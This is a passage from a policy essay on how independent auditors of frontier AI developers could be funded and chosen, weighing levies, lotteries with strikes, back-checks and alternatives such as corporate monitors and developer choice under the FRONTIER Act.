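Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most organisations that assess frontier AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. They list alternatives, including payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, contributions from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, and an industry-wide levy. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have more reason than a developer to want accurate results. But they say there is too little evidence to recommend any one funding arrangement.

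Insurers would be an unreliable source of money, because developers can choose their insurer or go without one. Business users have an interest in safe models, but each would prefer that someone else paid, and a hospital might not want to fund tests for cyberattacks. Philanthropists do not sell models, but some invest in companies that do, and any philanthropist can change priorities from one year to the next.

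A compulsory levy paid into a pool looks more dependable. To use invented prices, if five audits cost $5 million each and back-checks added a fifth, the total would be $30 million a year. If each developer had revenue of $5 billion, the threshold for the federal bill's "very large" category, the levy would be 0.12 percent of their combined revenue. The law should set the levy by formula, because a pool that relied on yearly requests to developers for money would depend on them much as an individual auditor does now.

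Gujarat's flat fee would need changes. Pollution audits involve roughly the same measurements at every plant, but an AI audit may turn up something that takes another month to investigate. With a fixed fee, the auditor would pay for that month itself. The pool's manager could approve extra hours instead, without asking the developer. The fees also need regular review, as California's medical evaluators found when theirs stayed the same for 15 years.

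The pool should also pay for back-checks that repeat a fifth of the work in every audit. Copying Gujarat's rate by repeating one audit in five would use the same money but achieve little, because there would be only one back-check a year and each of the 12 auditors would expect one every 12 years. If an audit had 20 separate tests and the auditor had faked three, repeating four at random would catch at least one fake 51 percent of the time. If the auditor had faked only one, the chance would be 20 percent.

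Repeating an AI test is harder than taking a second water sample. Brundage and colleagues report that results can change substantially with small differences in how evaluators run a test, which version of the model they use, or even when they send their questions. Developers sometimes update a model during an evaluation. The developer would therefore have to keep an unchanged copy of the model until the back-check was over, and the first auditor would have to record exactly what it did.

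It also matters who does the checking. In Gujarat the engineering colleges never audited the same class of plant, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked. Two AI auditors from the same small register might be rivals, or might go easy on each other, expecting a favour in return. A government institute could do some of the checks, and the federal bill's power to order extra assessments might give them a legal basis.

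Accuracy bonuses would be risky. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their results matched a second physical measurement, but an AI auditor rewarded for agreeing with a second auditor would have a reason to guess what that auditor was likely to write. That would encourage auditors to blend in, as labour arbitrators do. Paying bonuses for finding planted faults would be safer, because the right answer is known.

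A pool also cannot stop a developer from offering its auditor other work. An auditor that earns $5 million from the pool and hopes for a $10 million consulting contract from the developer it audits is not usefully independent. Conflict-of-interest rules would have to forbid such contracts for some years after the audit as well as before it.

### Access as a way to reward and punish

Even an auditor with a guaranteed fee needs the developer's cooperation. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors may avoid damaging findings because they want access to the developer's future models. This pressure would remain under the ballot, since an auditor with 5/12 of an appointment a year will spend much of its time on other projects. If these include research on unreleased models, a developer could punish a harsh report by ending the auditor's access to them, without striking anyone or withholding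 a fee. The one-fifth loss in the earlier example does not include this lost access.

Auditors may also have different degrees of access. An auditor may only be able to send a model questions and read its answers, or may also see the model's written reasoning and internal workings, or the company's training data and documents. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, internal workings or even basic documentation of how a model was trained. Evaluators seldom had more than a few weeks with a model before its release. Some also faced tight limits on how many questions they could send, or worked with developers that switched to a weaker version of the model, without telling anyone, when their computers were busy.

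Many of these problems are probably accidental, which makes deliberate obstruction hard to prove. They can weaken an audit as much as choosing a lax auditor would. If 2 of 100 test records reveal a serious fault, a diligent auditor who reads 60 of them has an 84 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the developer supplies records so slowly that the same auditor can read only 20, the chance falls to 36 percent.

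Contracts also let a developer influence an assessment's scope and publication. Some developers will not promise to keep an evaluator's test questions out of their training data, so their next model may do well on the test only because it was trained on the questions. A company that knows when an audit is coming can also prepare for it. Gujarat's plants knew the dates of their audits and could run their pollution controls on those days, which is one reason the back-checks were unannounced.

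Standard terms could remove much of this leverage. They would list the records and kinds of access every auditor gets, set deadlines for supplying them, and forbid training on the auditor's tests. The auditor would log each request and the date of the reply, then send the log and its full report directly to a public body. If a developer missed a deadline without a good reason, the auditor could record the matter as unverified instead of having to assume all was well.

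Access for research outside the audit is harder to protect, because much of it is voluntary and a developer can end it for ordinary commercial reasons. A law could require developers to offer every auditor on the register the same research access. To shut out one critic, a developer would then have to shut out all 12 auditors, including those it liked.

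## A full selection procedure and its alternatives

The ballot, objections, strikes and fee pool affect one another, so writing them out as one procedure helps show where it fails. This version follows the English struck jury closely and gives each side three strikes. Earlier calculations suggested that one strike per side was enough, but including three shows how many auditors the extra strikes remove.

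### From 15 auditors to one

Suppose a register lists 15 auditors and a developer needs a new one.

| Week | Step | Names left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every auditor tells the keeper of the register whether it has staff free. Three do not, and the keeper sets them aside. | 12 |
| 2 | The keeper draws seven names in public and puts the other five in random order as reserves. The developer and all 12 auditors disclose their ties. | 7, and 5 reserves |
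| 4 | The developer and the opposing striker file all their objections on the same day. | 7, and 5 reserves |
| 8 | An outside panel upholds objections to two of the seven, and the first two reserves replace them. | 7, and 3 reserves |
| 9–10 | After a coin toss, the two sides take turns to strike one name each working day until each has struck three. | 1 |
| 11–14 | The auditor signs standard terms, sets up secure access and works alongside the outgoing auditor. | 1 |
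| 15 | The new term begins. | 1 |

The sides object to the reserves when they object to the first seven, so a replacement does not start another round of argument. If a side misses its turn to strike, the keeper removes a name for it by lot. An auditor that declared itself free and then refuses the job should lose its place in the next few draws unless it has a good reason.

The appointment lasts two years, and the auditor may not serve the same developer in the term that follows. A fee pool pays it.

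The keeper also draws a second auditor by lot to check the first by repeating a fifth of its tests. This draw should include the auditors that the two sides have just struck, so that a strict auditor the developer kept from leading the audit could still be drawn to check it.

### When too few auditors are eligible

Giving each side three strikes requires seven eligible names. With five or six, each side gets two strikes, and with three or four it gets one. If the number is even, the keeper first removes one name by lot. With two names, the keeper draws one. With one or none, the regulator decides whether to accept the remaining auditor, appoint a government institute, or waive a minor conflict and publish its reasons.

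How often each rule would apply depends on how many auditors are available and what share of them are ineligible. Suppose five developers go through the procedure one after another, and each auditor can take only one of them. The first developer has 12 auditors to draw from and the fifth has eight. In the example, the panel removed two of the nine auditors it considered. If that is the usual rate and conflicts are independent, the full procedure nearly always works for the first developer. It usually fails if half of all auditors are ineligible for any given developer, the rough guess used earlier.

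| Strikes a side | First developer, 2 in 9 ineligible | Fifth developer, 2 in 9 ineligible | First developer, half ineligible | Fifth developer, half ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 97% | 44% | 39% | 4% |
| Two | 3% | 48% | 42% | 33% |
| One | Under 1% | 8% | 17% | 49% |
| None | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% | 14% |

Selection gets harder once auditors are serving their terms. If three of the 15 auditors lack capacity, four are serving other developers and one has just finished a term with this developer, only seven remain. If each of those seven independently has a 50 percent chance of being ineligible, the chance of having enough names for three strikes a side is less than 1 percent, and the chance of having too few for even one strike a side is 23 percent.

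Fifteen may also be optimistic. Weil (2026) notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Connecticut's pilot scheme lets the state approve at most five independent verification organisations (IVOs). If half of the five were ineligible on average, each side could have one strike only half the time, even if all five were available.

Three strikes a side cause trouble even when there are enough names. In the example, ten of the 12 available auditors might be eligible. If both sides rank them the same way by strictness, the three strictest and the three most lenient can never get the job. That leaves four, and anyone who knows the field could name them in advance. With one strike a side and three names drawn, eight of the ten could serve. To shut out only a tenth of the eligible auditors, the register would need 60 of them with three strikes a side, or 20 with one.

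So one strike per side should be the ordinary rule for a register of this size rather than the fallback, and it also saves most of a week.

### Delay, lost knowledge and secrecy

A developer that already has an auditor can avoid a gap by starting the ten-week procedure before the old term ends. The outgoing auditor's term should end on a fixed date regardless, or a developer that liked its auditor could keep it by delaying the selection. A newly covered developer has less room for delay, because Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, both count 90 days (just under 13 weeks) from when a developer first qualifies.

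Auditors could not keep to this calendar if they had to get security clearance after being appointed. In the United States, a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor anyone seeking a clearance, and the checks can take many months. The government would therefore have to sponsor auditors when they join the register. Clearing two people at each of 15 organisations means 30 clearances. Most would go unused in any one year, but they would cost less than clearing whole teams, and two people can examine the classified part of an audit.

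The procedure is too slow to repeat for every new model. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act calls for ongoing assessment. An IVO would have seven days to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, and at most 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. An auditor must already be in place to meet those deadlines, so the ballot should choose one for a period rather than for each model. The back-checker is then already available when an incident requires a quick second opinion.

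Each change of auditor loses some knowledge. Suppose an auditor takes six months to learn how a developer works, and until then finds faults at half its usual rate. It would average 75 percent of its usual rate over a one-year term, 88 percent over two years and 92 percent over three. Most of the gain comes from the second year, which is why the term is two years. A successor should also inherit the working papers. This saves time, and an auditor that knows its successor will soon read its notes has one more reason not to leave out an awkward finding.

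Changing auditors also exposes a developer's secrets to more people. With a team of ten and a new auditor every two years, 50 people would see confidential material over a decade, not counting back-checkers. The selection itself need not reveal much, because auditors can disclose their shareholdings and past jobs without learning anything about an unreleased model. A fixed calendar also helps, because if selection began only when a developer finished training a dangerous model, the public draw would reveal that the model existed.

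### Drawing teams or individuals

The procedure assumes that the register lists whole organisations, but few organisations have every skill an audit needs. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, distinguishes between generating facts about a developer, for example by trying to break into its computers, and analysing whether all the facts support the developer's claim of safety. He thinks these tasks probably call for very different skills and sees little benefit in having the same organisation do both.

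If he is right, the ballot and strikes matter most for the reviewer, who decides what the evidence means and what is missing. Specialists could run the tests under standing contracts with the fee pool. This would ease the shortage in fields where only one or two groups can run a test, because those groups would not face strikes. But the reviewer would need the power to order unplanned tests, or the developer could influence the verdict by limiting the facts available.

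Reviewers could also be individuals. If 15 organisations each had four qualified people, the register would hold 60 names. A conflict of interest would then remove one person instead of a whole organisation, and academics could join without forming a company. However, colleagues share an employer that may want the developer's goodwill. If the keeper drew three reviewers at random, at least two would work for the same employer about 15 percent of the time, so the rules would have to allow only one reviewer per employer.

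Three strangers would also need time to learn to work together, and they would lack an organisation's secure computers, insurance and support staff. A consortium registered as a standing team avoids these problems, but it occupies several organisations whenever it is drawn. The best arrangement for a small field may be a panel of individual reviewers with a permanent secretariat that provides the computers and staff.

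### Other ways to choose

The table compares the one-strike form of ballot and strike with six alternatives. The last column assumes the panel has already removed auditors with conflicts of interest.

| Method | Likely bias | Fit of expertise | Delay | Political exposure | Eligible names needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot and one strike a side | Towards the middle, if both sides know the auditors equally well | Depends on the entry test | About ten weeks | Moderate, if an official makes the opposing strike | 3 |
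| Free choice by the developer | Towards leniency | Good, if the developer wants a good audit | Short | Low | 1, but more for a real choice |
| Appointment by the regulator | Towards whatever the government wants | Good, if officials know the field | Weeks or months | High | 1 |
| Pure lottery | Only that of the register | Depends on the entry test | About eight weeks | Low | 2 |
| Rotation in a fixed order | Little at first, but the developer can court the next auditor | Poor | Very short | Low | 2 |
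| Opposing side shortlists three of five drawn names, developer chooses | Towards the middle | Better, since the developer can pick the best fit | About ten weeks | Moderate | 5 |
| Company names three, agency picks one | Towards leniency, but less than under free choice | Good | Months, if the agency rejects nominees | High | 3 |

The two shortlists look alike but give very different results, because chance decides who is available in one of them. Suppose 12 auditors are eligible and their strictness is spread evenly from 0 to 1, as before. If the developer may nominate any three, it names the three most lenient. An agency that wants a strict audit then picks the strictest of those three, whose expected strictness is 0.23. This is higher than the 0.08 expected if the developer chose freely, but lower than the 0.5 expected from a lottery.

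Each time the agency rejects the most lenient nominee and the developer puts forward the next on its list, expected strictness rises by about 0.08. The agency would have to do this three or four times to match a lottery.

If the opposing side could shortlist any three of the 12, the bias would run the other way and expected strictness would be 0.77. Drawing five names by lot first, then letting one side shortlist three and the other choose, brings the result back to the middle. This method did slightly better than secret vetoes in the New York University experiment. In AI audits, it also lets the developer use its inside knowledge to pick the most suitable of three acceptable auditors. But it needs two more names than one strike a side, and a small register may not have them.

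### Corporate monitors: the company names three

American prosecutors use a version of the last method in the table. When a company settles a criminal case, it sometimes agrees to a monitor, an outside lawyer or other specialist who checks for a few years that the company is preventing further offences. A 2018 Justice Department policy, summarised on JD Supra, gave the company 20 business days after signing the agreement to propose three candidates. A committee that included an ethics official then reviewed them. The department's *Consumer Protection Branch Monitor Selection Policy* (2023) also has the company rank its three nominees.

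If the department rejects a nominee, the company has to find another. Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Monitorships Delayed as Justice Department Vets Picks* (2022) reported waits of four months for a monitor at Glencore, a mining company, and nine months at NatWest Markets, a bank. After each rejection, the company had to interview more candidates and the department's committee had to conduct another review. Senior officials then had to give final approval. A department official blamed some of the delay on companies that argued until the last minute about whether to have a monitor.

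Hui Chen, a former consultant to the department, told Bloomberg Law that a monitor appointed late misses the chance to influence a company's strategy at the start. Sandra Moser, a defence lawyer who used to run the department's fraud section, thought it punitive for delays to keep a monitor in place after the company's three-year agreement should have ended.

Both sides may be biased. The company interviews and ranks the candidates, while lawyers at the US Department of Justice have often worked at the law firms competing for the job. To limit bias on the company's side, a policy of the department's Antitrust Division requires the company to certify in writing that it will not employ its nominees or be affiliated with them. Politics also affects the system. Monitors fell out of favour in Donald Trump's first term, and Joe Biden's appointees revived them. In May 2025 the department's Criminal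 Division issued a policy that limited monitors' costs and required regular meetings between the company, the monitor and prosecutors, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025).

The method works despite all this partly because there are plenty of candidates. Partners at large law firms want the work, so a company can replace a rejected nominee and still find one with the right experience. The prosecutors also know what the company did wrong. An AI regulator would have perhaps three eligible auditors to choose from, so it could hardly keep rejecting nominees until the list improved. It would also often have to choose before anyone knew what was wrong.

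### Health-insurance appeals: nobody chooses

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment and rejects the patient's appeal, the patient can usually ask for an outside review, in which an independent review organisation has a suitable doctor examine the file. In states that run their own review process, federal rules that followed the Affordable Care Act of 2010 require the state or another independent body, rather than the insurer or the patient, to assign the reviewer at random or by another impartial method, such as rotation.

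The insurer pays for the review and must accept the result. A decision normally takes no more than 45 days, or 72 hours in an urgent case. No official picks a reviewer to suit a particular dispute, which limits political favour. The register also needs few organisations, since each can handle many cases and find a different specialist for each one.

A weaker version applies to many employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves instead of buying insurance. Their health plan contracts with at least three accredited review organisations and rotates cases among them, or uses another unbiased method such as a random draw. The plan is not allowed to reward a reviewer for upholding refusals. But the plan decides which organisations get a contract, and rotation alone would not stop it from dropping a reviewer that often sides with patients. An AI developer that picked three auditors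 and drew lots among them would raise the same doubt.

Assignment without any choice suits these appeals because if a careless doctor decides one badly, the damage is mostly limited to one patient, and the next case goes to someone else. A developer that drew a poor AI auditor would keep it for two years, so the entry test and the back-checks matter much more.

### The case for letting developers choose

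Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would let the developer pick from competing licensed IVOs. Fathom, a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. It wants the law to set one public standard, let verifiers compete to improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves inadequate. Fathom says it accepts no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

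Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the fullest case. He expects a free market to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes, who would set up verification firms. Each firm would build a track record, and developers would avoid any that were slow, incompetent or expensive. The threat of losing their licences would deter firms from biased or shoddy work. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares the proposed IVOs to the independent bodies that already check aircraft, drugs and company accounts.

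Much of this is persuasive. An auditor chosen by lot has little reason to work quickly, and a new firm with a better method may wait years to be drawn. A large register would solve many of the ballot's problems, and people are more likely to start auditing firms if they can win clients by being good at the job.

But competition improves only what the customer wants. A developer wants speed, low prices and competence in arranging the work, and may not want an auditor that finds more faults. Weil argues that competition would therefore push verifiers towards leniency, as it did with credit raters. He is also sceptical about licensing, because it would need a government body expert enough to second-guess a lenient verifier's technical judgements and independent enough to resist powerful companies. If the government had such a body, Weil says, it would have much less reason to hand the work to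 private verifiers.

This second argument goes a little too far. Checking a sample of an auditor's work, or testing whether the auditor finds planted faults, takes less skill than doing every audit. Still, licensing is a clumsy way to control auditors. If the register is short, revoking one auditor's licence might leave a developer with nobody to hire, and auditors would know this.

In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, but acknowledges that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification more naturally. It also leaves open whether there should be a single IVO or a market of them.

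Weil would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk loses money by getting it wrong. He admits this would not work for the most extreme disasters, which are the frontier laws' main concern, and would keep public oversight for those.

A lottery can keep some competition between auditors. Suppose 12 auditors take a yearly test, and the six that find most of the planted faults get three tickets each while the others get one. One of those six would then win the draw 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if all 12 had equal tickets. Auditors would compete on finding faults, although whoever designed the test would gain a good deal of influence over them.

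### Published proposals to take away the developer's choice

Anthropic (2026), which would itself be subject to such a procedure, proposed something similar in a policy framework published in June. It warned that developers might shop for the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones "could be randomly assigned to AI developers", particularly when the stakes are high. It also mentioned paying evaluators from a common industry fund. The framework does not explain how the draw would work or how to handle conflicts that emerge after it. Checking whether evaluators can find planted faults would probably be a better test than assessing their public reasoning, because a well-argued report can still miss the main problem.

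Others would have an institution choose. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund, run by an independent non-profit, that would select and pay assessors. Companies might contribute 0.05 percent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that a top company's contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million. Assessors would move on from a company after a set period. The fund's staff would know which company they were picking an assessor for, which would give them much the same power as the old Master of the Crown Office. It would be wise to have them draw lots among the suitable assessors.

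Some proposals stop at deciding who is qualified. According to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, AI accountability researcher Deborah Raji has called for an independent board to certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. Schwab (2026), in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, wants New York to accredit assessors and let developers choose unaccredited ones only during a transition of about 18 months.

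Only Anthropic's proposal uses a lottery, and none of these gives either side strikes.

### What a contract could do now

A developer could adopt most of the procedure now. It would agree with a group of auditors on a list and standard terms, then ask an outside body, such as an arbitration centre, to run the draw and rule on objections. A non-profit without ties to the developer could make the opposing strike. The contract could also set the auditor's term, provide for back-checks and bar the auditor from other work for the developer. Illinois requires a developer to "retain" an auditor but does not seem to stop it from promising to retain whichever one the draw produces.

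Several developers could go further and pool their fees. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could use its members' money to start their proposed fund. They think having an independent non-profit run it would help with the competition-law problems that arise when rivals pool money.

A regulator that settles a case against a developer could also require the ballot and strikes in the agreement, much as prosecutors require a monitor. The agreement would replace the developer's voluntary promise with a court-backed one, but only for as long as the settlement lasted.

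In a purely voluntary scheme, the developers most in need of a strict auditor are the least likely to join. A developer that did join could leave after a bad report, unless it had signed up for several years and faced a heavy penalty for leaving early. Auditors might also soften their reports to keep developers in the scheme.

Only a law could make every large developer take part, collect a levy from those that refuse to pay, and give a public office the power to strike. Government sponsorship of security clearances would also need official action, though perhaps not a new statute. A short amendment to the FRONTIER Act could change section 5(b) to require a very large developer to retain the IVO assigned to it, instead of any licensed IVO, and have the Under Secretary write the rules for the draw. If the bill passed without that amendment, the Under Secretary could apparently still order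 a repeat assessment under section 5(h) and choose the second IVO by lot. Developers would then pick their main auditor but not the one that checks the main auditor's work.
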